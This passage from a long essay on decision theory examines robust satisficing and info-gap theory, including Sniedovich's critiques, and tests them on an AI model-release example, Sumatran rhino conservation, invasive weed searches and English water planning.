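One such method compares the options two at a time. In the example with three staged versions, each version beats the broad release at three of the five factors, so the developer would reject the broad release without having to name a floor. Approval voting rejects it at a floor of 40 but chooses it at a floor of 60, which the broad release meets at two factors and the staged release at none. Pairwise comparison has a defect too, because with three or more options the majorities can form a cycle. But anyone who defends robust satisficing by analogy with voting has to explain why that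 defect is worse than depending on a floor.

### Options that are worse in every future

Slote's kind of satisficing allows choosing a dominated (inadmissible) option as long as it is good enough. Robust satisficing seems to allow this too. If the developer added 5 of pointless spending to the staged release, the release would still meet a floor of 0 at four of the six doubling factors, so the two versions would tie on the count.

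Mogensen and Thorstad answer that robust satisficing need only be a necessary condition for a rational choice. When several options tie, the decision maker can remove the dominated ones without losing robustness, because an option meets the floor whenever one that it dominates does. But removing dominated options is the easy part of the problem. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes a consensus among decision theorists that choices should respect dominance, and says that the hard part is choosing among the options that remain.

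Stewart proved that two plausible requirements contradict each other. The first is that if two options are equally likely to end in catastrophe, the decision maker may choose either. The second is that, all else equal, an option is better if its worse outcomes are less likely.

Suppose a developer thinks misuse by customers has a 2% chance and theft of the model a 1% chance, and that the two cannot both happen. Plan A would lose 1,900 from misuse and 100 from theft, while Plan B would lose 100 from misuse and 1,900 from theft. Both plans miss a floor of 0 in the same cases, so a count of passes rates them equally. Neither dominates the other, since each does better against one of the dangers. Yet Plan B is plainly better, because its large loss is half as likely. The developer can see this only by using the probabilities and sizes of the losses, which a pass-or-fail test leaves out. Stewart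 allows that a defender of precaution could stop requiring that such options be treated as equal and bring in other considerations. That would remove the contradiction, but only by adding a further rule for ties.

### A procedure for organisations

These objections treat robust satisficing as a standard for which choice is right. It might instead be a procedure that tends to produce good choices, in which case how well it has worked matters more than whether its logic holds up. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that there is hardly any evidence of this for long-term policy, because the methods are recent and the studies they know of examine how people use and perceive the methods, not how the policies turned out.

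Thorstad nevertheless defends the methods as procedures in *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*. A heuristic is a method that deliberately ignores some information to reach a good decision with reasonable effort. He argues that info-gap theory, RDM and planning with a few scenarios are all heuristics in this sense. Their users collect only the information that bears on the choice, and draw few conclusions from it. An info-gap analyst, for example, works out how large an error an option can tolerate but not how bad each failure would be. The methods also include guidance on building a model and looking for new options, not only on making the final choice. Thorstad thinks this suits large organisations, which make high-stakes decisions in groups and have the resources for computer modelling.

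On this reading, the right action may be the one with the highest expected value, even though calculating expected values is a poor way for an organisation to find it. Thorstad compares this to love for one's family. Acting directly out of love usually has better results than calculating the value of each kindness, which would make a person cold. Under deep uncertainty, he argues, a sufficiently detailed probabilistic model would be enormously expensive, and reputable consultants often refuse to build one because they could not make it reliable. Simple methods can also predict better than complex ones when data are scarce, because a complex model tends to fit noise in the data.

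The argument that robust satisficing saves computation is weaker than it looks for RDM. A team that has already simulated a thousand futures can calculate an expected value across them with little extra computation once it has a weight for each future. Agreeing on the weights is the hard part, and counting the futures in which an option passes avoids that discussion only by weighting them all equally. The argument about scarce data is stronger, since it applies however much computing power an organisation has.

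Thorstad also claims less than Schwartz and colleagues, who recommended robust satisficing even to an ideal reasoner. On Thorstad's reading, expected value can remain the standard of a right decision, and organisations that cannot apply it directly can use a floor instead. Whether a floor works for AI releases is then an empirical question.

### Who sets the floor

Schwartz and colleagues tell the robust satisficer to begin by asking what outcome would be good enough. Thorstad observes in *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* that this is fairly easy for one person, but that a group may not agree on how much would be satisfactory, or even on which goods to count. In the release example, the robustness curves cross at 50, so two board members who agree about every estimate will still favour different releases if one sets the minimum at 45 and the other at 55. A manager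 who wants a broad release can get one by setting the minimum at 55.

A manager could also get the release she wants by adjusting a probability. But if she puts the chance of ordinary misuse at 1%, she may find out within months that she was wrong, whereas nothing that happens after a release can show that 55 was the wrong minimum.

The 2024 harvest-planning study handles the problem by letting forest managers change the minimum and immediately see how the ranking of plans changes. In the release example, this would show a divided board that its members only need to agree on whether the minimum is above or below 50, not on an exact number. It would not help if they disagreed about that.

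Some floors come from outside the decision. A company that must repay a loan knows how much revenue it needs, and a legal limit on emissions applies whatever the managers prefer. The argument from catastrophe also assumes that people can recognise some outcomes as unacceptable without comparing them with the alternatives. This is credible for an uninhabitable planet but much less so for a release worth 49 when the board wanted 50, where the developer has little reason to treat the narrow miss as a failure.

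## Does info-gap measure the wrong kind of robustness?

A developer whose floor comes from a lender or a law still needs a sound way to compare how much error her options can tolerate. Info-gap theory measures this tolerance as distance from her best estimate. Since 2006 the mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, of the University of Melbourne, has argued that this measure is not new and does not suit severe uncertainty. He calls info-gap a "voodoo" decision theory, and Ben-Haim calls his discussion of it tendentious. Sniedovich's case rests on two short proofs, one that info-gap is a special case of maximin and one that an option's robustness score does not depend on how far from the estimate the truth could lie.

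### Info-gap as a form of maximin

Ben-Haim presented info-gap in his book as "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty". Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, answered by rewriting it as a maximin problem. In his version the decision maker chooses an option *a* and a horizon *h* together, and nature then chooses the worst value of *q* within that horizon:

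$$\max_{a,\;h\ge 0}\ \min_{q\in Q(h)} f(a,h,q),\qquad f(a,h,q)=\begin{cases}h & \text{if } G(a,q)\ge r\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If any value in *Q(h)* misses the floor, the worst-case payoff is 0. Otherwise, it is *h*. The decision maker therefore does best with each option by naming the largest horizon at which it always meets the floor, which is the option's info-gap robustness. In the release example at a floor of 0, the worst-case payoff is 14 for "staged, 14", 0 for "staged, 15" and 4 for "broad, 4". The maximin answer is the staged release at a horizon of 14, as before.

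The proof is correct, and it refutes the claim that info-gap is radically different, but it does not show that anything is wrong with info-gap. A very wide range of problems can be written as maximin problems, including a choice with no uncertainty at all, in which nature has only one move. Sniedovich himself objects to info-gap's reliance on a single estimate and its neighbourhood, not to its use of maximin, which he thinks other methods use properly.

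Ben-Haim replied by comparing info-gap with the usual form of maximin, in which the decision maker fixes the horizon. He accepts that an outside modeller can always translate one rule into the other. The robustness curves cross at a horizon of 1.5 and a floor of 50, so a modeller who sees a developer choose the staged release can describe her either as a maximin user with a horizon above 1.5 or as a robust satisficer with a floor below 50.

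The choice of rule matters to the developer, because a horizon of 3 and a floor of 70 lead to different releases. Ben-Haim advises asking which input she trusts more, her idea of how wrong the estimates could be or her idea of what she needs.

Both men are right, because they are discussing different maximin problems. In Sniedovich's problem, the payoff is the horizon and the floor is built into it, so the answer always matches info-gap's. In Ben-Haim's, the payoff is the expected value and there is no floor. His reply shows that a decision maker who swapped info-gap for ordinary maximin could choose a different release, but it doesn't refute Sniedovich's theorem.

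### The radius of stability

The other half of the novelty complaint concerns an older tool, the radius of stability, which is the size of the largest neighbourhood around a given point in which a system stays stable. Info-gap's robustness function is the same measure with "meets the floor" in place of "stays stable". Sniedovich (2010), in *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory*, calls the two equivalent. In *Response to Burgman and Regan* (2014), he dates the older model to about 1960 and concludes that info-gap did not fill a gap.

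The identity between info-gap's robustness measure and the radius of stability matters to a developer because it shows what kind of question info-gap answers. A radius of stability describes what happens when a system moves away from a point that matters, such as its normal operating state. Under severe uncertainty, that point is a guess. Sniedovich (2012), in *Fooled by Local Robustness*, therefore objects to using this kind of radius at all to measure robustness against severe uncertainty.

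### What lies beyond the nearest failure

If an option fails at some value of the uncertain quantity, it also fails at every larger horizon, because the error sets are nested and every wider set contains that value. Values farther out therefore can't change its robustness score. Sniedovich proved from this that the best option's robustness stays the same however large the full range of possibilities is, as long as the range extends a little beyond the point where that option first fails.

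A small example shows how this can mislead. Suppose the rate of misuse after a release could be anywhere from 0 to 100, with a best estimate of 1, and the floor is a limit on total harm. Option C is a release with an automatic shutdown that triggers when misuse reaches 3. Harm is tolerable below 2, and from 3 upwards the shutdown keeps it within the limit. Between 2 and 3, misuse is high enough to break the limit but too low to trigger the shutdown, so C fails. Option D has no shutdown but has tighter restrictions on use. It is acceptable up to 4 and fails above that.

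If the analyst measures error as plain distance from the estimate, C has a robustness of 1 and D a robustness of 3, so info-gap selects D. Yet C is acceptable on 99% of the range and D on only 4%. If the developer learned that misuse could reach 1,000, these shares would become 99.9% and 0.4%, but the robustness scores would stay at 1 and 3.

The choice also depends on where the estimate falls. D is more robust for any estimate below 3.5, and C is for any estimate above it. Sniedovich makes the same point with an investor who divides a sum between two securities and needs a value of at least 10 per unit invested. If she estimates the securities at 16 and 14, the most robust plan puts 60% in the first. At 20 and 10 it puts everything in the first, and at 10 and 20 everything in the second. A plan based on wild guesses is therefore a wild guess too. The same is true of expected value on a best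 estimate, which would put everything in the first security at 16 and 14 and everything in the second at 14 and 16. Sniedovich's example is a good reason to doubt any method that starts from a bad estimate, but it does not show that info-gap handles a bad estimate worse than expected value does.

The C and D example is more damaging, but it needs an option that fails in one range and becomes safe again further out. The broad and staged releases don't behave this way, because a higher chance of an incident always makes them worse. Once a release fails, it also fails at every higher chance, so the distance to the nearest failure describes the whole range. Automatic safeguards, changes of plan and rivals' reactions can break this pattern, because they may start only after things have become bad enough.

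### Is there a worst case to use instead?

Sniedovich contrasts info-gap with robust optimisation, which looks for the worst case over a whole region of possibilities instead of the neighbourhood of one point. In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (2012), Ben-Haim replied that this works only when the analyst can name a meaningful worst case, and that a worst case limited only by the laws of science can be too extreme to be useful.

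The release example supports his point. The chance of an incident cannot exceed 100%, so the worst case is a certain incident. In that case, a broad release loses slightly less than a staged one, and holding the model back loses nothing. That comparison is a poor basis for a decision. Maximin over the full range would hold back any model whose benefits are smaller than the losses from the incident, whatever the evidence about its safety. If the developer had to release the model, maximin would choose the broad release, because limits on access do not help once the incident is certain.

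A worst case over the full range doesn't favor option C over D either, since both fail somewhere between 0 and 100. C looks better because it fails on a much smaller share of the range, which a worst-case method doesn't measure. Sniedovich acknowledges that users of worst-case methods must choose a region that covers the adverse cases that matter without being too pessimistic. But choosing that region requires knowing roughly how wrong the estimate could be, which Ben-Haim's analyst doesn't know.

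So this reply is a good answer to anyone who recommends replacing info-gap with the global worst case. It does not answer the locality objection, because the lack of a better method is no evidence that the distance to the nearest failure is a good measure of robustness.

Ben-Haim answers the locality objection separately. He writes that info-gap starts from the analyst's models, as every theory of robustness does, but that this does not make it local. The analyst can be confident over a wide range around the models if the robustness is large, but only near them if it is small. She must judge for herself whether it is large.

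On this advice, the developer in the example should not trust D, since 3 is a small distance on a scale of 100. That is sensible, but the rule still ranks D above C, and a developer who had to choose between them by the rule would choose D. The advice also works only because the example supplies a scale. When nobody knows how far the truth could be from the estimate, the developer has nothing to compare the 3 with.

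### The return of plausibility

To judge whether a robustness of 3 is large, we have to judge whether the truth could plausibly be more than 3 away. Hayes, Barry and colleagues objected to this step in *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory* (2013), a review of the method's use in ecology, where they found that users brought in notions of plausibility ad hoc. Sniedovich's web page *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2008), which he updated when the review appeared, reproduces a passage in which Hayes and colleagues call plausibility "incompatible with the theory's core premise".

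In the C and D example, option D fails above 4 and option C fails between 2 and 3. Anyone who prefers D because it is less likely to fail must think a true value above 4 is less plausible than one between 2 and 3. Someone with no idea how likely different errors are could not think that, and the scores of 3 and 1 would give them no reason to choose one option over the other.

The developer also can't defend D just by believing that values near her estimate are more plausible than distant ones. Suppose again that the ratio of the truth to the estimate is lognormal with a median of 1. With a log-standard deviation of 1, C fails about 11% of the time and D about 8%, so D is the better choice. With a log-standard deviation of 2, C fails about 7% of the time and D about 24%. The two are equally likely to fail at a log-standard deviation of about 1.1, which means she expects her estimate to be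 within a factor of three of the truth about two thirds of the time. To defend D, she needs a fairly precise opinion about how reliable her estimate is.

How serious this contradiction is for info-gap depends on how one reads its premises. Sniedovich takes Ben-Haim's descriptions of severe uncertainty to mean that the estimate is a wild guess and likely to be substantially wrong. On that reading the contradiction is real, and he concludes that info-gap "cannot have it both ways", because the uncertainty is not severe if the estimate is good, and there is no point in searching around a bad estimate. On a milder reading, the analyst has a useful estimate but cannot bound its error, as is often true of a developer with some test results. She can think small errors more plausible than large ones without contradiction, but she then has some information about likelihood and has to use it when deciding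 how the error sets grow.

Hayes and colleagues were also concerned that results are sensitive to the initial estimates, that the analysis is local, and that users describe the growth of errors arbitrarily. They observed that ecologists had applied info-gap almost entirely to errors in a model's parameters. Most studies ignored errors in the model's structure and dependence between parameters, which can be just as severe. The release example has the same limitation, because it assumes the list of things that can go wrong is correct.

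### What the method's users answered

The ecologist Mark Burgman, who had co-written several info-gap studies, defended the method in a 2008 newsletter. He argued that a manager eventually has to settle on a plan, such as buying a reserve or building a fence, and then wants to know how far the estimate behind it could be wrong before the result becomes unacceptable. On the same web page, Sniedovich answers that the conservation papers used info-gap to find a robust plan, not to check one already chosen, and that in both cases the method ignores results beyond the nearest failure.

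Burgman's defence is sound for checking a plan. A developer who has already chosen option C would benefit from learning that trouble starts at a misuse rate of 2, only one unit above her estimate. The score is less useful for comparing C with another plan, because it leaves out what happens at misuse rates beyond the point where trouble starts. Sniedovich is right that most published uses are comparisons.

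McCarthy's criticism in *Contending with uncertainty in conservation management decisions* carries particular weight because he had published four info-gap papers himself. By 2014 he agreed with the critics that the theory's ability to handle uncertainty is overstated. His example is a manager deciding how long to search a site for an invasive plant, with rough estimates of how quickly a search finds the plant and of the extra cost if it escapes. McCarthy let the upper limit on each quantity grow in two ways, by multiplying the estimate by (1 + *h*) or by adding *h* to it, and described the choice between them as largely arbitrary. The most robust length of search depended on that choice, on the two estimates, and on how fast one error grew relative to the other.

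McCarthy also discusses a later defence by Burgman and Helen Regan (2014), who argued that people often cannot guess probability distributions reliably, so it may be more practical to draw a horizon around a model and ask whether the ranking of the options stays the same. McCarthy replies that the analyst still has to guess an initial estimate, which plays much the same role as a distribution's median, and a rule for how errors grow, which plays much the same role as its shape. He concludes that info-gap helps explore variation around an estimate but doesn't solve the problem it was meant to solve.

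Burgman and Regan's test is still useful when the ranking survives every reasonable guess. At a floor of 0, the staged release stays ahead of the broad one until its errors grow three and a half times as fast, so a developer who is sure that they grow no more than twice as fast doesn't need the exact figure. When the ranking changes, as in McCarthy's example, the test shows that the guess matters but doesn't help anyone make it. An info-gap study of conservation in South Africa, listed on Technion's *Environmental Regulation* page, also reports that results can be sensitive to the choice of uncertainty model, and recommends that later users justify theirs.

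Burgman and Regan also dismissed part of the criticism as haggling over terminology. This is fair for the argument about whether info-gap is really maximin or a radius of stability, since neither label changes which option it selects, but not for the locality objection, which can change the choice of option.

### Do the other methods escape?

RDM isn't centred on a single estimate. If an analyst spread simulated misuse rates evenly from 0 to 100, C would pass in about 99% of them and D in about 4%, so RDM would select C. But RDM's choice depends on the range, much as info-gap's depends on the estimate. On a range from 0 to 5, C and D each pass 80% of the time, and on any shorter range that still includes C's failures, D does better. Info-gap ignores the size of the range, which can almost entirely determine RDM's answer. Counting futures also implicitly weights them.

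RDM can also miss a failure that info-gap would find. If the analyst simulated misuse rates of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, none would fall between 2 and 3, where C fails. C would pass every test, and the developer would release it without knowing that it fails close to her best estimate. An info-gap analyst would find this failure by searching outwards from that estimate for the nearest one.

Long, Sim and Zhou's optimisation version, which minimises fragility, lies in between. It measures distance from a reference distribution, but it also counts failures at any distance if they are large enough. If C and D exactly meet the target wherever they are acceptable, and every failure misses it by the same amount, fragility is that amount divided by the distance to the nearest failure. The method then selects D, as info-gap does. If instead C misses the target by 5 wherever it fails, while D's shortfall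 grows by 10 for each unit of misuse above 4, C's fragility is 5. D's is about 9.7, because at a misuse rate of 100 it misses by 960 at a distance of 99, so the method selects C.

| Criticism | Info-gap | RDM | Minimising fragility |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is a form of maximin | Yes | No, when the analyst counts futures | Yes, it limits the worst ratio of shortfall to distance |
| It ignores everything beyond the nearest failure | Yes | No, but it ignores everything outside the chosen range | No, but distant failures count for less |
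| The answer depends on a starting point | Yes, the best estimate | Yes, the chosen ranges | Yes, the reference data |
| The description of error is partly arbitrary | Yes, how the sets grow | Yes, how the futures are spaced | Yes, how distance is measured |
| It relies on plausibility while claiming to do without it | Yes, on the stricter reading | No, analysts state which ranges they think plausible | No, it treats the data as evidence |

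Only the complaints that info-gap ignores results far from its estimate and makes no judgement of plausibility are specific to it. The fragility method has an advantage when its reference distribution comes from plentiful data, as in managing stock, because that distribution is then much better than a guess. For a new kind of AI model, the reference distribution would be open to the same doubt as an info-gap estimate.

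An info-gap analyst can avoid the locality problem by mapping every value at which each option meets the floor, instead of stopping at the nearest failure. The analysts did this for the climates that Boston's reservoirs could withstand. For C and D, the map would show one narrow band of failure near the estimate and one very wide band that starts a little farther away. She would then have to judge which band is more likely to contain the true value, and the robustness scores of 1 and 3 would no longer decide the choice.

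## What happened when conservation managers used it?

In their review, Hayes and colleagues counted more than twenty info-gap analyses by ecologists. One reanalyzes a decision about the Sumatran rhino, and enough time has passed to see what happened to the animals.

### The Sumatran rhino

By the mid-1980s, only a few small groups of Sumatran rhinos remained, scattered across Southeast Asia. In 1987, Maguire, Seal and Brussard used a decision tree to rank ways of saving them by expected utility, and captive breeding came first. *Robust Decision-Making under Severe Uncertainty for Conservation Management* (Regan, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2005) uses a smaller version in which managers could move rhinos elsewhere in the wild (translocation), create a new reserve, or breed rhinos in captivity. The analysis assumes that exactly one of four causes is behind the decline, although Regan and colleagues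 thought all four were probably acting together. For each option, it gives the chance that the population lasts 30 years under each cause.

| Cause of decline | Probability | Translocation | New reserve | Captive breeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic accidents | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Loss of habitat | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Poaching | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| Disease | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
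| Expected chance of lasting 30 years | | 0.095 | 0.14 | 0.195 |

Demographic accidents are chance events, such as several deaths in one year or a run of calves of the same sex, that can wipe out a small population.

The info-gap version lets every number in the table be wrong by up to a fraction *h*, as long as the four probabilities still add up to 1. In the worst case every chance of survival is lower by that fraction. The probabilities also shift towards demographic accidents, where all three options do worst. That cause has half the total probability, so raising it by a fraction *h* uses up exactly what comes from lowering the other three by *h*. For captive breeding, the other three causes contribute 0.19 to the expected chance and demographic accidents contribute 0.005, so the worst chance is

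$$(1-h)\big[0.19(1-h)+0.005(1+h)\big]=(1-h)(0.195-0.185h)$$

The same steps give (1 − *h*)(0.14 − 0.05*h*) for the reserve and (1 − *h*)(0.095 − 0.045*h*) for translocation. The next table shows each option's robustness at six floors.

| Lowest acceptable chance | Translocation | New reserve | Captive breeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 12% | 0 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
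| 7% | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 5% | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 2% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The curves for captive breeding and the reserve cross at an uncertainty horizon of about 0.41, where both options guarantee about a 7% chance that the rhinos last 30 years. The reserve is therefore the more robust choice only for a manager who would accept a chance of 7% or less, and even at 5% it is only slightly more robust.

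It is hard to see why anyone would call a 7% chance of survival good enough. No law or lender sets such a figure, and Regan and colleagues do not defend one. They say there is no need to choose the floor in advance, and illustrate three. No option can meet 28%, captive breeding is the choice at 12%, and the reserve is the choice at 7%. The analysis is useful for showing a manager how low her floor would have to be before the reserve became the better choice, but it can't justify setting the floor that low. Since the outcome here is already a chance of survival, choosing the reserve means giving up five and a half percentage points of estimated survival in return for protection against errors that all go the wrong way at once.

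The published figure makes the reserve look better than this. Regan and colleagues report that the two curves cross at a horizon of about 0.15, and that captive breeding is the worst of the three options beyond 0.4. Their table and formulas put those crossings at about 0.41 and 0.71. Both published values appear if the worst case takes probability first from the causes that an option handles best and lets it fall to zero, but the paper's formula does not let any probability fall by more than the fraction *h*. With the published crossing, the reserve is the better choice at any floor below about 11%, so a manager who needs at least 10% would choose the reserve from the figure and captive breeding from the formulas.

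The paper omits a better argument for the reserve. Zoos had almost no experience of breeding this species. According to Mongabay's *Doomed or viable?* (2021), nobody had recorded a captive-bred birth since 1889. The estimates for captive breeding therefore deserved wider error than those for a reserve. If errors in the chances of survival under captive breeding grow twice as fast as the other errors, the curves cross at a floor of about 11%, and the reserve is the robust choice below that. An analyst in 1987 could have known that captive breeding was more uncertain, but she would have had to choose the factor of two herself.

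### What became of the rhinos

Regan and colleagues write that captive breeding failed to increase the rhino population when managers tried it, and that catching wild animals substantially harmed at least some populations. They list five possible explanations. The analysis may have left out relevant causes, treated overlapping causes as exclusive, assumed that the situation would stay the same, or used the wrong numbers. Or the numbers may have been right and the rhinos unlucky. The info-gap analysis in the paper deals only with errors in the numbers.

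The failure is also weak evidence against choosing by expected value, because the programme did not begin with the 1987 analysis. *The most endangered extant rhino species is now on the verge of extinction* (Payne, Dixon and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a 1984 meeting in Singapore. Some attendees opposed any capture, so the compromise was to catch only "doomed" rhinos, those with no good prospect of contributing to the species' survival where they were. Between 1984 and 1994 teams caught 40 rhinos in Indonesia and Malaysia, many of them too old, injured or infertile to breed without technical help. By 1995 nearly half were dead and none had bred successfully in captivity, according to Mongabay's *A herd of dead rhinos* (2018).

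Results improved later. One pair at Cincinnati Zoo produced three calves, the first in 2001. One of them moved to a sanctuary in Sumatra's Way Kambas National Park in 2007 and fathered more calves. Villellas (2026), in *Two Sumatran rhinos at an Indonesian sanctuary are pregnant*, reports that the sanctuary has had five births since 2012 and now holds ten rhinos, its full capacity. Two of its females are due to give birth in May 2027. Between 34 and 47 Sumatran rhinos remain in the wild.

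Mongabay's *The rhino reckoning* (2018) found that some people regard the programme as a colossal failure, while others point to the calves as proof that it eventually worked. A captive population has survived for 30 years, the measure used in the table, though it is tiny.

The rhinos left in the wild did badly too. Payne and colleagues write that only one of the wild groups that existed in 1984 survives, much reduced, and that Malaysia's last two rhinos died in 2019. Villellas reports that the International Rhino Foundation counts up to four isolated populations but considers only one large enough to be viable. Nobody tried the new reserve as the table describes it, so its 14% remains untested, but the record of the existing protected areas gives little reason to think it would have done better than captive breeding.

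Payne and colleagues think the mistake was too little breeding. Payne belongs to the Borneo Rhino Alliance and has taken a side in this dispute for years, but the argument bears directly on the table. They argue that the greatest danger was that the scattered survivors had stopped reproducing, and that the remedy was to bring fertile animals together in captivity. That problem is close to the table's category of demographic accidents, where captive breeding gets its lowest score, 1%. If that cell were 20%, captive breeding would have an expected chance of 29% and would be more robust than the reserve at every floor. The info-gap analysis could not have revealed such an error, because the cell rises only to 2% even at a horizon of 1, and the method uses the worst case anyway.

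The value of captive breeding also depended on which rhinos the teams caught. Payne and colleagues cite a 2013 model in which the captive population had an 85% to 98% chance of dying out within 50 years unless it received more fertile animals from the wild. About 16 such adults would have brought the risk below 10%. A table with a single column for captive breeding leaves out this difference, which was probably larger than the difference between captive breeding and a reserve.

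### One weed search under several rules

McCarthy's 2014 review allows a cleaner comparison, because it applies several rules to one small problem. The problem is the manager's search for an invasive plant, and McCarthy counts every cost in hours of work. In his main example there is a 40% chance that the plant is there. Removing it costs 3 hours if the manager finds it, and dealing with it later costs 10 hours if she does not. The chance of missing a plant that is there falls with the length of the search, *x*, so the expected total cost is

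$$L(x)=0.4\big[10e^{-2x}+3(1-e^{-2x})\big]+x$$

If the manager doesn't search, the expected total time is 4 hours. Under maximin, the manager assumes the plant is present. The review also covers a manager who wants the best chance of keeping the actual total time below a limit.

In the table's info-gap rows, the expected cost must stay within 4 hours. These rows apply McCarthy's additive and multiplicative errors to the extra cost of an escape, and both divide the detection rate by (1 + *h*). The chance that the plant is present stays at 40%. The costs in the table assume that McCarthy's estimates are right.

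| Rule | Hours of search | Expected cost | Expected cost if the plant is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | 0.86 | 2.56 | 5.11 |
| Minimax regret | 0.67 | 2.60 | 5.49 |
| Maximin | 1.32 | 2.72 | 4.82 |
| Best chance of an actual cost within 4 hours | 1.00 | 2.58 | 4.95 |
| Best chance of an actual cost within 6 hours | 3.00 | 4.21 | 6.02 |
| Info-gap, adding *h* | 1.31 | 2.71 | 4.82 |
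| Info-gap, multiplying by (1 + *h*) | 1.77 | 3.05 | 4.97 |

Most of the rules lead to nearly the same average time. Maximin, which people often call too pessimistic, takes about ten minutes longer on average than the best search. The exception is the 6-hour limit, which makes the manager search for so long that she would do better on average not to search at all. She searches for 3 hours because that leaves exactly the 3 hours she needs to remove the plant, and the limit gives her no reason to finish sooner. The longer search reduces her chance of going over 6 hours from about 7% to 0.1%. That might be worth it to someone with a single site and a fixed budget, but over a hundred sites it would waste about 165 hours.

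McCarthy points out that this rule does have one advantage. The manager needs to know only the costs and her limit, not how likely the plant is to be there or how quickly a search finds it. But McCarthy doubts that managers have a sharp limit above which they stop being content.

The two info-gap answers differ by almost half an hour at a limit of 4 hours, and by much more as the limit loosens. At 6 hours, adding *h* gives a search of about 1.4 hours and multiplying gives about 3. How error is described therefore matters more here than the choice between maximin and expected cost.

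### Money, owls and weeds

Some conservation studies give a clear answer. Arnold and colleagues (2014) compare ways of managing the Kuiseb River in Namibia, where people and plants compete for water from unpredictable floods. According to the abstract in Technion's *Ecological and Environmental Economics*, a list of info-gap and related studies, uncertainty about the floods made every strategy perform worse but did not change which was best. A manager there could therefore choose without knowing how wrong her estimates were. The best strategy limited the strongest plant competitor, which left more groundwater for other plants with little loss to people.

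The choice is less clear-cut in a study by Chisholm and Wintle (2012), in which a landowner decides between conserving native vegetation and planting foreign timber trees while the prices of carbon and water are uncertain. If both prices are equally uncertain, conservation is more robust for a landowner who needs a high return, and the plantation is more robust for one who will accept a low return. If the carbon price is much more uncertain than the water price, conservation is more robust. An economist could find evidence about how much each price varies, which nobody could do for the rhino table.

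The budget can matter as much as uncertainty when choosing a conservation plan. Wintle and colleagues (2011) studied how to spend money protecting fynbos, a species-rich South African shrubland, from climate change, and found that the best investment switches twice as the budget grows. Post van der Burg and colleagues (2014) found that for burrowing owls in Nebraska, the plan that maximised the number of owls was best and stayed robust when there was enough money for every site. Below about half that budget, a plan based on owls per dollar did better.

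Managers face a similar question of effort when they decide whether to stop looking for an invasive plant. McCarthy describes work on this by T. Regan and colleagues (2006). The optimal solution has to allow for every possible later rediscovery. A simple formula that assumes nobody will see the plant again gives a good but not optimal answer, and managers can use it without a specialist. This supports Thorstad's defence of simple procedures, but the evidence comes from comparing the formula with a model's optimum, not from the field.

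Most of these results rest on assumed inputs. Regan and colleagues took the rhino probabilities from their reading of the literature and say that the chances of survival were "assigned subjectively" to illustrate the method. McCarthy chose round numbers for the weed search. The owl study used field data to predict how the birds would respond, but it simulated the decision and used a hypothetical conservation target.

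None of these studies followed a site or a species after a manager had used robustness to choose an action. The outcome for the rhinos is known, but nobody used info-gap to decide how to manage them. McCarthy wrote in 2014 that nobody had yet examined whether the models behind such methods are accurate enough, and that evidence on how well the methods cope with uncertainty would be extremely valuable. Weed control would be a good place to collect that evidence, because agencies search many similar sites and learn within a few years which plants they missed and what the escapes cost. They could set search times at some sites to meet a minimum acceptable outcome and at others to minimize expected cost, then compare the costs.

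## What happened when water planners used it?

Water planners can compare decision rules more fairly than conservation managers can, because they can use one computer model of a river system to score every plan in every simulated future. Hipel and Ben-Haim (1999), in *Decision making in an uncertain world*, proposed info-gap modelling for decisions made with high uncertainty and little information, and gave sustainable water management as an example. Direct comparisons with other methods came more than a decade later, several of them in England.

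English water companies already had a planning method, which *Comparison of Robust Optimization and Info-Gap Methods for Water Resource Management* (Roach, Kapelan and colleagues, 2016) describes. A company must write a plan every five years. It makes its best estimate of future supply and demand, looks for the cheapest way to meet the demand, and adds a safety margin calculated from probability distributions. The margin allows for a moderately wrong estimate, but the company does not test its plan in futures very different from the one it expects.

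### Same system, different plans

*Selecting Portfolios of Water Supply and Demand Management Strategies Under Uncertainty* (Matrosov, Padula and Harou, 2013) applied least-cost optimisation and RDM to the Thames system, which supplies London. In another 2013 paper, Matrosov, Woods and Harou compared RDM with info-gap on the same system. According to Roach and colleagues, the two methods led to different plans.

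The info-gap analysis in that second paper moved all the uncertain quantities together, so each step combined a somewhat drier river with somewhat higher demand. Roach and colleagues object that this leaves out many combinations, such as a much drier river with unchanged demand. The omission doesn't affect the result if less water and more demand always make a plan worse, because the worst case at each horizon is then the one where both have moved furthest. It does matter when the future is a fifty-year sequence of river flows, since one sequence can be drier early on and another drier later.

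Korteling (2015), in *A Robustness Assessment Methodology for Water Resources Planning under Severe Uncertainty*, found that robustness curves crossed in English water planning, meaning that some plans that looked worse when the assumed errors were small looked better when the errors were large. A company that relies on the usual safety margin may miss this reversal, because the margin covers only a limited range of error.

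Planners can also put a floor on an expected value, as in the release example. *Risk, robustness and water resources planning under uncertainty* measures London's risk as the expected annual cost of restrictions on water use, and defines a system as robust if that cost stays tolerable over a wide range of futures. Officials can see how much extra investment each gain in robustness requires. They still have to decide what cost is tolerable, but they can express it in pounds.

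*Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (Hall, Lempert and colleagues, 2012) compares info-gap and RDM on greenhouse gas emissions rather than water, but the team includes leading users of both methods. They tested four emissions strategies in a model of the world economy and climate. In the model, a major Atlantic current may collapse once carbon dioxide passes an unknown level, at great economic cost. The team ran the model with 2,662 combinations of values for four uncertain quantities. The two methods led to similar but not identical recommendations. The team traced the differences to the order of the steps in each method, the treatment of gains and losses, and the use of partial information about probabilities.

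Sniedovich (2011), in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, reviewed a preprint of this study and asked why anyone would search outwards from an estimate when there were only 2,662 cases to check. He also complained that the team had not published the function that turns each case into a payoff, so nobody could reproduce the results. Both complaints are fair. The four strategies produced 10,648 results in total, which would fit in a spreadsheet.

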